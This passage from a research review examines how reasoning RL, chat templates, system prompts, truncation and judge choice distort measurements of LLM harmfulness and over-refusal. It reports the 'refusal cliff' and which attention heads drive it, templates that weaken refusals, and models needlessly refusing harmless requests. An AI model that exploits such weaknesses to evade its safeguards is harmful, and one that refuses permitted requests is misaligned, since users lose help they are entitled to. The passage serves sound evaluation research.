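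Off-the-shelf judges became much less accurate as the categories became finer. Kakkar and colleagues improved them substantially with fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues trained a small classifier that reached an F1 of 91.8% on their own benchmark, about 36 points above Llama Guard 4. Models can therefore learn to judge traces, though a classifier has an advantage on the benchmark whose labels it was trained on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied most of the labels in *HarmThoughts*, after eight people had labelled 691 sentences from 13 traces.

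### The refusal cliff

A safe-looking trace doesn't guarantee a safe answer. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) looked for the point at which a model becomes unlikely to refuse. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates the probability of a refusal from a model's internal activations, and applied it at every token from the start of the request to the end of the trace.

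In models with poor safety scores, the estimated probability of refusal rose during the trace and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then fell sharply at the last few tokens, where the model closes its trace before answering. Yin and colleagues call this the refusal cliff. They traced it to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Disabling 3% of the heads brought attack success rates below 10%.

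The probe may partly detect a harmful subject rather than an intention to refuse, because its examples of refusal came from AdvBench and its examples of compliance came from ordinary conversations. The experiment with attention heads is stronger evidence because it changed what the models did.

The cliff doesn't appear to be a general result of reasoning RL. Yin and colleagues found little or no cliff in the Phi and Qwen3-Thinking models, and they list Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking among their RL-trained models. Their layer-by-layer analysis used two distilled models. But the cliff would explain why a judge can find nothing wrong with a trace and still rate the answer after it as harmful, as happened with Qwen3.

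### When a trace should count

If users can read the reasoning trace, it makes sense to count it, because a working method for breaking into a network is just as useful when a refusal follows it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model gets the trace as part of the output, with no provider to remove it. For someone deciding whether to release such a model, an answer-only score can therefore leave out real harm.

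That argument is weaker for models whose developers hide the trace. In 2025, Li and colleagues wrote that almost all providers showed full traces to users. In 2026, Latif and colleagues could not audit raw traces from the three commercial systems they tested. If nobody outside the company sees a trace, it can't directly help a user, though it may help the developer find out why the model complied.

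A visible trace can also discuss harm without giving any help. To weigh up a request, a model has to consider its purpose and what could go wrong, and a strict judge may penalise that reasoning. For example, *HarmThoughts* labels a sentence as harmful if it invents a harmless motive for the user, because it moves the model toward compliance. This label is useful for studying how a model fails, but the sentence gives the user no harmful information.

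Li and colleagues add a middle level for traces that hint at a harmful method without giving the details needed to carry it out. Counting these partly harmful traces as unsafe raises the unsafe rate from 36% to 46% in a subset of their training data, where 1,565 of 4,358 traces were harmful and 452 were partly harmful.

The right score therefore depends on the claim. Ans, which both checkpoints have, is the score to use for whether RL made a model more willing to give harmful answers. Any is appropriate for whether a released model exposes its users to more harmful material, because it covers everything they can read. If RL gave a model visible traces that it didn't have before, and some contain usable instructions, the added exposure is real, but it isn't evidence that the model refuses less often.

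### Responses that never reach an answer

Longer reasoning makes a model more likely to reach the output length limit before it answers. The evaluator can exclude such a response, count it as safe, or count it as unsafe. If c is the share of responses that contain an answer and u is the unsafe rate among those answers, these choices give measured unsafe rates of u, c · u, and c · u + (1 − c), respectively.

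VibeThinker-3B shows how much this can matter. In the main audit by Latif and colleagues, it answered only 765 of 1,200 AILuminate requests, and 140 of those answers were harmful. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which they say VibeThinker-3B was trained from, had an unsafe rate of 15.5%.

| Treatment of the 435 missing answers | VibeThinker-3B | Difference from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Count as safe | 11.7% | −3.8 points |
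| Leave out | 18.3% | +2.8 points |
| Count as unsafe | 47.9% | +32.4 points |

The same outputs can therefore show a modest safety gain, a small loss or a very large one. Latif and colleagues left out the missing answers and warned that they weren't refusals. Leaving them out is also risky, because it assumes the missing answers would have been harmful as often as the others. A model that agrees to write malware may need far more text than one that refuses, in which case the length limit would remove harmful responses more often than safe ones.

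A higher limit wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the model was often stuck in a loop. The unfinished responses had a median length of about 58,000 characters, compared with 4,300 for the finished ones, and 87% of the unfinished responses on AILuminate repeated the same long passage at least three times. Latif and colleagues had used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. In the restoration experiment, they sampled with some randomness and set a smaller limit, and VibeThinker-3B answered 97.1% of the time.

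Publishing c solves much of the problem, because readers can then calculate the lowest and highest possible unsafe rates. These differ by 1 − c, so the range is 2.9 points at 97.1% completion and 36.2 points at 63.8%. The completion rate has to be measured on the harmful requests themselves, because it can be different on other tasks. Latif and colleagues trained one version of VibeThinker-3B using GRPO with a safety reward. It left 49 of 200 math problems unanswered, about twice as many as the original model, but its completion rate on harmful requests was 97.8%, slightly higher than the original's.

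A low token limit can also cut off an answer. In the Olmo 3 audit, Instruct checkpoints could write up to 1,024 tokens, RL-Zero checkpoints 4,096 and other local reasoning models 12,000. Every Olmo 3 response had an answer, but a judge can't flag harmful details that the limit cut off. This could make the Instruct models look slightly safer than the Think models.

Benchmarks of judges can lose responses in the same way. Wu and colleagues used four models to generate outputs for 1,993 requests, which would give 7,972 sets of request, trace and answer. They kept 5,000 after removing those without a trace or an answer. If the removed outputs were unusually long, the classifiers may do worse on full-length traces than in the published results.

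### How length changes a judge's errors

Even if every response is complete, a longer text gives a judge more opportunities to find something wrong. Suppose an evaluator splits a safe output into m passages, has a judge check each one separately, and counts the output as harmful if the judge flags any passage. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of safe passages, and its errors are independent, the false alarm rate for the whole output is

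1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

With f = 1% and 20 passages, the rate is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If RL doubles the output to 40 passages, the rate rises to 33%, and the evaluator reports a 15-point safety loss even though every passage is safe.

Reasoning traces are long enough for false alarms on individual sentences to add up. In *HarmThoughts*, the average trace had 39 sentences for DeepSeek-R1-32B and 80 for OpenThinker-7B. If its errors were independent, a judge with a 1% false alarm rate per sentence would wrongly flag about 32% of safe 39-sentence traces and 55% of safe 80-sentence traces. Errors probably cluster, because sentences in a trace share a topic and a style, so the true rates would be lower. An evaluator can measure the per-trace false alarm rate by running the whole procedure on safe outputs of each length.

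Longer output also increases actual harm. If each passage has a 0.5% chance of revealing something dangerous, doubling the output from 20 to 40 passages raises the share of harmful outputs from 9.5% to 18.2%. RL caused this increase by making the model write more, although any given passage is no more likely to reveal dangerous information.

A judge that reads the whole output at once may make the opposite mistake and overlook harm in a long text. Li and colleagues found that moderation tools often missed dangerous steps in the middle of a trace when the conclusion was safe. The effect on a comparison is easiest to calculate when the software truncates the text. Suppose 10% of traces contain one harmful passage, equally likely to be anywhere, and the judge sees only 6,000 characters. If RL lengthens the average trace from 6,000 to 12,000 characters, the judge sees about half of each trace.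 The observed rate then falls from 10% to about 5%, and the evaluator would wrongly report that RL had halved the rate of harmful traces.

The more likely error depends on the judge. Latif and colleagues gave the same responses to three judges, and Claude Haiku flagged about 23% of them, compared with 16% for a GPT model and 11% for Claude Opus. In 134 of 246 disagreements, Haiku alone called the response unsafe. Those responses were often borderline explanations, very short answers or long discussions of a harmful topic. Haiku was also the judge in the main audit, including the Qwen3 comparison, so some of the harm it reported in traces may be false alarms of this kind.

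### Changing the length of the thinking

RL changes many things at once, so a drop in safety as traces grow longer doesn't show that length caused the drop. A better test varies the amount of thinking while keeping the weights fixed. Yin and colleagues did this by cutting traces short and inserting the end-of-thinking marker, which forced the model to answer. As they removed more of the trace, the refusal cliff shrank and the models refused more often. They show this result in a graph but give no numbers in the text.

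The result suggests that some of the loss of refusals comes from the thinking itself and not only from changes to the weights. But cutting a trace also removes its content, which may include the excuse or plan that led to a harmful answer. To separate length from content, researchers could lengthen traces with harmless filler or shorten them while keeping the full argument. Switching thinking off, as in the Qwen3 comparison, also changes the prompt format.

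Two training runs by Latif and colleagues offer a further, weaker check. Both used a method that makes random changes to a model's weights and favours the changes that earn a higher safety reward, but one run also kept the weights close to the original model's. Mean response length fell by about a quarter in both runs, from 794 to 612 tokens with this constraint and from 798 to 587 without it. The Full unsafe rate fell by 5.5 points with the constraint and by 1.7 points without it, and the smaller drop could be chance. Shorter responses alone are therefore unlikely to explain the larger drop.

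## How much of a measured change comes from the chat template and thinking mode?

Turning off a model's thinking changes its input as well as its output, because the switch works through the chat template. Instruct models and reasoning models also tend to come with different templates. Two models tested on the same 440 harmful requests can therefore receive quite different input text.

### What a template adds to a request

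A chat template places the user's request inside a longer string, all of which the model reads. Role markers show where the user's message begins and ends and where the assistant's reply begins. A system prompt is a standing instruction, for example to be helpful and safe, that usually comes before the request. Some templates insert a default system prompt when nobody supplies one.

A reasoning model's template may end with an opening thinking marker, so the first word the model writes is part of its reasoning trace. To turn thinking off, a template can include an empty thinking block, with nothing between the opening and closing markers. Evaluators sometimes add a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to the request, as Cho and colleagues did in their otherwise minimal template.

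Here is one harmless request in three templates, with the special markers described in words:

| | Plain text | Chat with a safety prompt | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | The word "Question" | A system prompt that asks for helpful and safe answers, and a marker that opens the user's turn | A marker that opens the user's turn |
| The request | How do I sharpen a kitchen knife? | How do I sharpen a kitchen knife? | How do I sharpen a kitchen knife? Let's think step by step. |
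| After the request | The word "Answer" | A marker that closes the user's turn | Markers that close the user's turn, open the assistant's turn and open the thinking |
| What the model writes first | A continuation of the text | The reply | The trace |

A capable model would probably give much the same advice about knives in all three cases. Refusals can depend more on the format. Refusal training makes a model more likely to refuse when the input resembles the training data, which usually has chat markers around a harmful request. The model will often refuse in other formats too, because the request is the same, but the training doesn't guarantee that it will refuse equally often.

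The opening thinking marker also matters because a habit of starting with an apology helps only if the model is about to reply. Models without a trace usually refuse at once, but *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* points out that in a reasoning model the decision whether to refuse can come at any point in the trace.

Later training can also weaken refusals more in one format than in another. Suppose every math problem in an RL run uses the same chat template. Each update mainly changes what the model writes after text that resembles the training text, which includes the template, so any side effect on refusals could be largest with that template.

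### Fine-tuning Llama 2-Chat under different templates

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with SFT in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat on GSM8K math problems three times with each of five templates, then tested each resulting model under all five. The safety test had 400 direct requests about malware, illegal drugs, phishing and disinformation. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a score of 5 counted as harmful.

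The table shows three of the templates. The minimal one adds little more than the chat markers, the Alpaca one also introduces the request as an instruction that describes a task, and the third adds Meta's recommended safety prompt.

| Unsafe rate (%) | Tested with minimal template | Tested with Alpaca template | Tested with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.75 | 4.75 | 0.00 |
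| Fine-tuned with minimal template | 11.00 | 20.50 | 1.08 |
| Fine-tuned with Alpaca template | 8.08 | 46.42 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuned with safety prompt | 6.83 | 18.92 | 18.08 |

In each column, the model trained with the same template has the highest rate. The third row shows how much the measured effect of fine-tuning can depend on the test template. Fine-tuning with the Alpaca template raised the unsafe rate by 41.7 points when the test used that template, by 5.3 points with the minimal template, and by 1.0 point with the safety prompt. An evaluator who tested the original model with the Alpaca template and the fine-tuned one with the safety prompt would report that fine-tuning made the model safer, because the unsafe rate would fall from 4.75% to 1.00%.

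The original model's refusals also depended on the chat markers. Its unsafe rate was 11.75% in a plain question-and-answer format, about four times its rate with the minimal chat template.

Lyu and colleagues recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one when the model is deployed. Llama 2-Chat kept most of its gain in math accuracy under this strategy. They say nobody yet understands well why it works. Their experiments used SFT, so we can't assume that the side effects of RL on math would also be concentrated under the template used in training. If they were, a safety test with the RL run's own template would show the largest loss, and a test with the older template could miss most of it.

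The wording of a request can have a similar effect. Lyu and colleagues wrote 100 requests that begin like a GSM8K word problem and end by asking for a social media post that encourages dangerous behaviour. With the minimal template, fine-tuning raised the unsafe rate on these requests from 4% to 22%. Mixing 2,483 examples of safe responses into the training data reduced the rate on the direct requests to 0.25%, but the rate on the math-like requests was still 14%. A standard benchmark could therefore show no loss of safety after math training even if the model became less safe on requests that look like math.

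### System prompts

A system prompt can change a model's unsafe rate by more than most of the effects that studies attribute to reasoning training. On the same 400 requests, the original Mistral-7B-Instruct had an unsafe rate of 50.0% with the minimal template and 4.5% with Llama's safety prompt.

The prompt can also change the apparent effect of training. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8K with the minimal template. Its unsafe rate then fell from 27.25% to 22.75% when they tested it with that template, but rose from 0.75% to 4.50% when they tested it with the safety prompt. The fall could easily be chance in a test of this size, but the rise is too large for that. Fine-tuning seems to have made the safety prompt less effective.

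Default settings can add a system prompt without the evaluator noticing. The software for two of MosaicML's MPT chat models inserts one unless the developer overrides it, while Mistral's official code includes its safety prompt only if the developer turns it on. Two evaluators could both use the default settings but test one model with a safety prompt and the other without.

In a more recent safety-restoration experiment, Latif and colleagues trained the reasoning model VibeThinker-3B with a system prompt that told it to decide first whether a request was safe. Of the three methods in their main comparison, GRPO had the highest average training reward, 0.855 out of 1. But when they tested the GRPO-trained model without the prompt, its unsafe rate was 15.2%, almost the same as the original model's 15.4%. The high reward may have come largely from the prompt. The test also used different requests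 and sampling settings, so the prompt isn't the only possible explanation.

### Switching thinking on in Qwen3

The Qwen3 comparison by Latif and colleagues is less confounded because the weights are the same with thinking on and off. Here are the full results for final answers to 1,636 harmful requests, as judged by Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Qwen3 size | Unsafe rate, thinking off | Unsafe rate, thinking on | Paired difference (points) | 95% interval | Exact p-value |
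|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | +6.16 | 3.86 to 8.40 | < 0.001 |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | +9.24 | 7.08 to 11.39 | < 0.001 |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | +3.18 | 1.50 to 4.86 | < 0.001 |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | +1.72 | 0.06 to 3.44 | 0.0535 |

The paired differences cover only requests that the model answered in both modes, so they don't exactly match the gaps between the two rates. The p-values come from McNemar's test, which uses only the requests where the model gave a harmful answer in one mode but not the other. If thinking made no difference, these requests should split about evenly between the two modes.

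The 8B model gave harmful answers to 28 more requests with thinking on than with thinking off. The p-value implies that roughly 112 requests got a harmful answer only with thinking on, and roughly 84 only with thinking off. An imbalance that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. The interval just excludes zero while the p-value is just above 0.05 because they were calculated by different methods.

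Nobody trained the models between the two measurements, so the gaps of up to 9 points come entirely from the change of mode, which includes both the different prompt and the trace the model writes. A team that tests a starting checkpoint with thinking off and the RL-trained model with thinking on could therefore see a gap of this size even if the RL run had not changed the model's behaviour in either mode.

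The size of the gap depends heavily on the judge. On the SORRY-Bench requests alone, that benchmark's own judge put the 8B model's rate at 37.1% with thinking off and 58.6% with thinking on, a gap of 21.5 points. Part of this gap could come from the judge scoring the trace as well as the answer, but Latif and colleagues don't say what text it received for these requests.

*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) made the same comparison with 2,000 harmful WildJailbreak requests and Llama Guard 3 as the judge. Thinking raised the rate of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% for Qwen3-8B, from 32.3% to 35.6% for Qwen3-14B and from 30.9% to 41.5% for Qwen3-32B. The 6-point gap for the 8B model is more than three times the gap Latif and colleagues measured with Claude Haiku.

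But thinking doesn't always make Qwen3 less safe. In *SafeRBench*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that thinking increased risk in the smallest (0.6B) and largest (235B) models but improved safety in mid-sized ones. They used 1,128 requests, and their measures include how harmful an answer is and how feasible it would be to carry out, so the results aren't directly comparable with an unsafe rate. Even so, because the findings on mid-sized models disagree, researchers can't correct a mismatched comparison by subtracting a fixed amount for thinking.

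### Thinking off is not the model before RL

A hybrid model with thinking off is a poor substitute for its starting checkpoint, even when the developer hasn't released that checkpoint, because both modes use weights that have already been through reasoning training. If that training weakened refusals in both modes, comparing them would miss the shared loss.

Hybrid models retain some reasoning behaviour with thinking off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B's outputs on MATH500 problems were about a quarter as long with thinking off as with it on, but 92% of the thinking-off outputs contained implicit reasoning. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) reports that hybrid models with thinking off write longer and more reflective responses than a pure instruct model.

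Closing the thinking block doesn't guarantee a direct answer. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) examined AutoThink, a method that uses RL to teach a model when to think. After the first training stage, responses that opened with the signal for non-thinking mode still averaged 10,845 tokens on AIME 2024 problems, compared with 11,976 in thinking mode. The training gave a higher reward for correct answers in non-thinking mode, so the model had learned to signal that mode and then reason at length.

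These studies measured reasoning on math and similar tasks, and responses to harmful requests may differ. An evaluator can check by reading a sample of the responses generated with thinking mode off.

### Testing both models under both templates

To separate the effect of RL from the effect of the template, an evaluator can test both checkpoints under both templates. Here are invented results:

| Unsafe rate | Old template | New template | Change due to template |
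|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 5% | 14% | +9 points |
| After RL | 6% | 15% | +9 points |
| Change due to RL | +1 point | +1 point | |

If the evaluator tests each model only in its own template, the rate appears to rise from 5% to 15%. One point of that increase comes from RL, and the other nine come from the difference in test procedure. A difference in procedure could also lower the measured rate and hide a loss of safety, for example if only the new template included a safety prompt.

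The measured change from RL may differ between the two templates, as the Llama 2-Chat results show for SFT. If the two changes are very different, their average describes neither, so a paper should report both.

Detecting a difference in the RL contrast between templates takes more data than detecting the contrast itself. With 440 requests in each of the four tests and unsafe rates near 10%, the margin of error is about 4.0 points for each RL contrast and 5.6 points for the difference between them, if the responses are independent.

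The test is easiest when the starting checkpoint already writes reasoning traces, as the DPO checkpoint of Olmo 3 Think does, because both models can then use the same template. An instruct model that has never seen a thinking marker may behave oddly after one, for example by never closing its trace. In that case, the evaluator should report how often the model reaches an answer, and could also use a neutral template familiar to both models.

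Base models are even harder to compare because they have no chat template. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tests the Olmo 3 base model on XSTest in a plain-text format, with the first words of the response already supplied. Its reference points, the Instruct model and an SFT checkpoint of Think, use their own chat templates and get no supplied words. The gap between the base model and these references therefore reflects differences in both training and format. Running the later checkpoints in plain text as well would help separate the two.

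Studies of RL's benefits face the same problem. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, retested several RL-trained models with the same prompts and matched sampling settings. DeepScaleR's accuracy on AIME 2024 was 38.5%, compared with the 43.1% its developers reported. Tu and colleagues list changes in templates and dataset versions among the causes of such gaps, along with differences in sampling and scoring.

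### The difference that users meet

A developer might reply that nobody uses the RL-trained model in the old template. Users meet each model in its own format, so if harmful answers rise from 5% to 15% when a company replaces one with the other, the 10-point increase is real. This is correct, and a test that used only the old template would be a poor guide to the new product. The four measurements answer different questions:

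| Comparison | Difference in the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Each model in its own template | +10 points | How much more often will users get harmful answers after the switch? |
| Both models in the old template | +1 point | Did RL change how the model responds in the old format? |
| Both models in the new template | +1 point | Did RL change how the model responds in the format that users will now meet? |
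| Starting checkpoint in both templates | +9 points | How much would the new template have changed the rate without RL? |

The distinction also affects what the developer should do. In the example, changing the RL recipe could remove at most one point of the increase, so the developer would do better to revise the template or add a safety prompt, then test again. If most of the increase had appeared within each template, those changes might still help, but the developer should look for the cause in the RL run.

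One could also count the new template as part of the RL, since the run is meant to make thinking useful and a company would have little reason to turn thinking on without it. The 10 points would then be the effect of deciding to build a reasoning model. That is a reasonable way to assess the decision, but it doesn't support the claim that rewarding correct answers eroded the model's refusals.

For open-weight models, there may be no single difference in safety as deployed, because anyone who runs a model can change its template. The official default can also change. Meta first released the code for Llama 2-Chat with a default safety prompt, then removed the prompt to make the model more helpful. The update didn't change the weights, but developers who relied on the default would have been running a less cautious model.

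## What if the model refuses less of everything?

Removing a safety prompt, as Meta did with Llama 2-Chat, can make a model more likely to answer harmless requests as well as harmful ones. RL could have the same effect. If practice at answering every math problem makes a model more likely to answer any request, its unsafe rate rises, but it also refuses fewer harmless requests. An evaluator who tests only harmful requests can't distinguish this model from one that has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

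### How researchers measure over-refusal

A model can err by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, and the unsafe rate counts only the harmful answers. Measuring over-refusal requires harmless requests that look harmful, and the over-refusal rate is the share of them that a model refuses. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) shows a model declining to explain how to blow up a balloon, much as it declines to explain how to blow up a house. The XSTest benchmark has 250 safe prompts of this sort, in ten types, along with 200 unsafe ones. OR-Bench contains harmless requests on subjects such as historical violence, medical procedures and security research.

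This rate also depends on the judge. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026), an anonymous submission to the COLM 2026 conference, identified refusals both by keyword search and with a language-model judge. Keyword search counted 78% of GPT-5 Mini's responses to OR-Bench requests as refusals, while the language-model judge counted 3%. The 78% comes from one run and the 3% is an average over three, but variation between runs is very unlikely to explain such a large gap.

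### Separating discrimination from caution

Signal detection theory, a method for studying how well an observer picks out a signal from noise, can separate the two explanations. Imagine that a model forms some level of suspicion about each request and refuses if the suspicion exceeds a threshold. Harmful requests arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap. Let H be the refusal rate on harmful requests and F the refusal rate on harmless ones. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.95) ≈ 1.64 and z(0.2) ≈ −0.84. Then

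d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The first quantity, d′, measures how far apart the two groups are, in standard deviations. A higher d′ means the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. The second, c, measures how high the threshold for refusing is. It is negative when the model tends to refuse and positive when it tends to comply.

Here is an invented model before RL, with two possible results of the run:

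| | Before RL | After RL, higher threshold | After RL, worse discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 5% | 12% | 12% |
| Harmless requests refused | 20% | 8% | 20% |
| d′ | 2.49 | 2.58 | 2.02 |
| c | −0.40 | +0.12 | −0.17 |
| Average of harmful refused and harmless answered | 87.5% | 90% | 84% |

Both runs raise the unsafe rate by 7 points. In the middle column, the model separates harmful and harmless requests about as well as before but has a higher threshold for refusing. In the last column, it answers more harmful requests without refusing fewer harmless ones.

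### When the average improves and more harm gets through

The bottom row of the table shows why one combined score is risky. In the middle column, the average rises from 87.5% to 90% even though the model answers more than twice as many harmful requests. The safety calibration score in *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?*, H − F, has the same weakness because the average is (1 + H − F)/2. Safety calibration would rise from 0.75 to 0.80 here.

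Both scores give the two errors equal weight. The invented run raises the rate of harmful answers by 7 points and lowers the rate of needless refusals by 12, so it counts as an improvement unless a harmful answer is more than 1.7 times as bad as a needless refusal. Few people would think that helping someone blow up a house is only 1.7 times as bad as refusing to help someone blow up a balloon. But harmless requests are usually far more common than harmful ones. If a service received 100 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones that look suspicious, the run would produce 7 more harmful answers and 120 fewer needless refusals.

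The choice of weights can change which model looks better. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini refused 96% of harmful requests and 49% of harmless ones, while GPT-4.1 Mini refused 90% and 7%. GPT-4.1 Mini scores much better when the two kinds of request are weighted equally. The models tie when harmful requests get seven times as much weight, and o4-mini is slightly ahead when they get nine times as much.

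An average can also make a model look less safe when it has become more cautious. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares safety training methods by a "safety" average of four error rates, three for harmful responses and one for over-refusal on XSTest. After training with one method, DirectRefusal, Qwen3-4B gave fewer harmful responses on all three harmfulness benchmarks. But its over-refusal rate rose from 0.8% to 32.0%, which raised the average error from 22.6% to 26.1%. The same reversal occurred in two of the other three models.

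*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* combines the rates differently. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with RL that rewards exploring harmful ideas in the trace and then giving a safe answer, with a separate reward for helpfulness on harmless prompts. The headline score is the quadratic mean of s, the share of attacks the model resists, and r, the share of harmless prompts it answers:

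√[(s² + r²)/2]

The new model scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for RL that rewarded only the safety of the answer on harmful prompts. But because the score squares both rates, it favours models that do much better on one measure than the other. A model that refused everything would score 0.71, slightly more than one that got 70% right on both measures. A score of 0.930 could mean 93% on both, or 86% on one and 99.5% on the other. The paper's chart avoids this ambiguity by plotting both rates for every model.

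### Is a higher threshold a real loss of safety?

A model that refuses less of everything is less safe at its default settings, because it answers more harmful requests. Someone who wants malware benefits equally whether the model became less inclined to refuse overall or worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The argument is stronger for open-weight models, whose users can remove any cautious system prompt that a developer adds.

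The other answer is that the model needs recalibrating, which a system prompt or some light fine-tuning could do. In the invented example, if the model in the middle column kept its d′ of 2.58 and went back to refusing 20% of harmless requests, it would answer 4.1% of harmful ones, slightly fewer than before RL. But the model in the last column would have to refuse about 35% of harmless requests to get back to answering 5% of harmful ones.

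This arithmetic assumes that developers can change a model's caution without affecting its discrimination, but the evidence for this is mixed. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, a safety prompt made Mistral-7B-Instruct far safer, but fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo seemed to make its safety prompt less effective.

The drawbacks of crude fine-tuning can also outweigh its benefits. DirectRefusal reduced Qwen3-4B's harmful responses on HarmBench only from 38.2% to 33.1%, while making the model refuse almost a third of XSTest's safe prompts. The refusal training that Huang and colleagues tested reduced harm much further, but it also greatly reduced reasoning accuracy.

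Better safety examples may help a model answer more harmless prompts without complying with many more harmful ones. Kim and Kim fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 general instructions and 256 safety examples, whose responses either opened with a stock refusal and then explained it or gave only the explanation. Without the stock refusal, the model answered 71% of safe XSTest prompts instead of 39%. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on AdvBench and rose from 2% to 6% on MaliciousInstruct. That 4-point rise is small next to the 32-point gain on safe prompts, and d′ rises with either harmful set. However, Kim and Kim started from base models, so their results show that a few hundred examples can set both error rates but don't show that they can repair a model after reasoning RL.

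A direct test would run both checkpoints under a series of system prompts, from permissive to strict, and measure how often each model answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. If the two models answer equally many harmful requests whenever their over-refusal rates match, the RL run changed only the refusal threshold. If the RL-trained model answers more harmful requests at every matched rate, it has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and adjusting the threshold would not fully reverse the loss.

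### Where d′ can mislead

The formulas assume that suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread for harmful and harmless requests. If the spreads differ, moving the threshold alone changes the measured d′. Suppose harmless requests have a mean suspicion of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and harmful ones have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Raising the threshold until over-refusal falls from 20% to 8% would increase the measured d′ from 2.28 to 2.47, even though neither distribution had changed.

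The value of d′ also depends on how hard the two sets of prompts are. On OR-Bench, o4-mini refused about half of the harmless requests. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* also gave it 25 harmless requests from real ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had wrongly flagged, and it refused none of them. A d′ from one pair of benchmarks therefore can't be compared with a d′ from another pair.

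Using the same prompts before and after RL removes that problem, but the results can still be misleading if the prompts are too easy. In tests by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek's distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters refused one of the 250 safe XSTest prompts (0.4%). One more refusal would lower d′ by 0.24. If RL made this model more permissive, its over-refusal rate could hardly fall, so d′ could drop even if only the threshold had moved. OR-Bench would be a better choice for a model like this if the model refused more of the OR-Bench prompts.

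Sampling error also matters. With 440 harmful and 250 harmless requests and the rates in the middle column, the 95% margins of error are about ±0.38 for the change in d′ and ±0.19 for the change in c, assuming the responses are independent. The rise of 0.52 in c would be too large to attribute to sampling error, but the true change in d′ could be a moderate fall despite the measured rise of 0.09.

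People may also disagree with the labels. HarmBench labels a request for a persuasive article in favour of fossil fuels as harmful, while OR-Bench labels a request for a marketing tactic that "slightly bends the truth" as harmless. A model that wrote the article but refused to suggest the tactic would have a lower d′, though many people might agree with its choices.

Finally, d′ measures a model's behaviour, so it can fall even if the model still recognises harm. This would happen if RL made the model more likely to talk itself into answering harmful requests, as in the traces that Yong and Bach studied.

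### What both error rates show for released models

*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* tested five pairs of reasoning and instruct models. In each of three runs, every model received 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and 100 harmless ones from OR-Bench. The last two columns below are calculated from the two refusal rates the paper reports. Each cell gives the reasoning model's figure first.

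| Reasoning / instruct model | Harmful refused (%) | Harmless refused (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 / V3 | 85 / 78 | 14 / 24 | 2.12 / 1.48 | +0.02 / −0.03 |
| QwQ 32B / Qwen2.5 72B | 78 / 75 | 4 / 3 | 2.52 / 2.56 | +0.49 / +0.60 |
| o4-mini / GPT-4.1 Mini | 96 / 90 | 49 / 7 | 1.78 / 2.76 | −0.86 / +0.10 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking / Instruct | 89 / 95 | 46 / 31 | 1.33 / 2.14 | −0.56 / −0.57 |
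| Gemini 2.5 Flash / 2.0 Flash | 91 / 97 | 39 / 32 | 1.62 / 2.35 | −0.53 / −0.71 |

None of the five reasoning models refuses less of everything than its instruct counterpart. The Qwen3 models differ almost entirely in discrimination. The thinking model answered more harmful requests and refused more harmless ones, with nearly the same threshold. o4-mini refused more requests of both types, especially harmless ones. R1 did better than V3 on both harmful and harmless requests. The paper treats only the DeepSeek, OpenAI and Qwen3 differences as reliable, because with 100 prompts of each type, a difference in H − F smaller than about 0.14 would be hard to detect.

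Sampling settings can also affect how often a model refuses harmless requests. In a smaller test with more random sampling, R1's over-refusal rate rose from 14% to 28%, while its refusal rate on harmful requests barely changed.

These pairs have the comparison-model problem described earlier, so they don't isolate reasoning RL. The paper calls the Qwen3 pair its strongest controlled comparison and describes it as one base model with thinking on or off. But at other sizes, Qwen has released Thinking and Instruct models that were post-trained separately, so the models in this pair may differ in more than whether thinking is on.

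The paper also argues that R1's advantage requires GRPO, because a Qwen model distilled from R1 refused 65% of harmful requests, compared with R1's 85%, at the same 8% rate of over-refusal. R1 is about 20 times larger than the distilled model and has a different base model, so RL is only one of several possible causes. The paper hypothesizes that a late stage of R1's training, which included a reward for harmlessness, caused the difference. If so, the result is weak evidence about the effects of rewarding correct math.

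The distilled model is a real example, refusing fewer harmful requests than V3 (65% against 78%) and fewer harmless ones (8% against 23%). Safety calibration is almost the same for both, at 0.57 and 0.55, but c is +0.51 for the distilled model and −0.02 for V3. Safety calibration alone does not show that the distilled model answered 35% of harmful requests and V3 only 22%.

### A ranking of 32 models by unsafe responses

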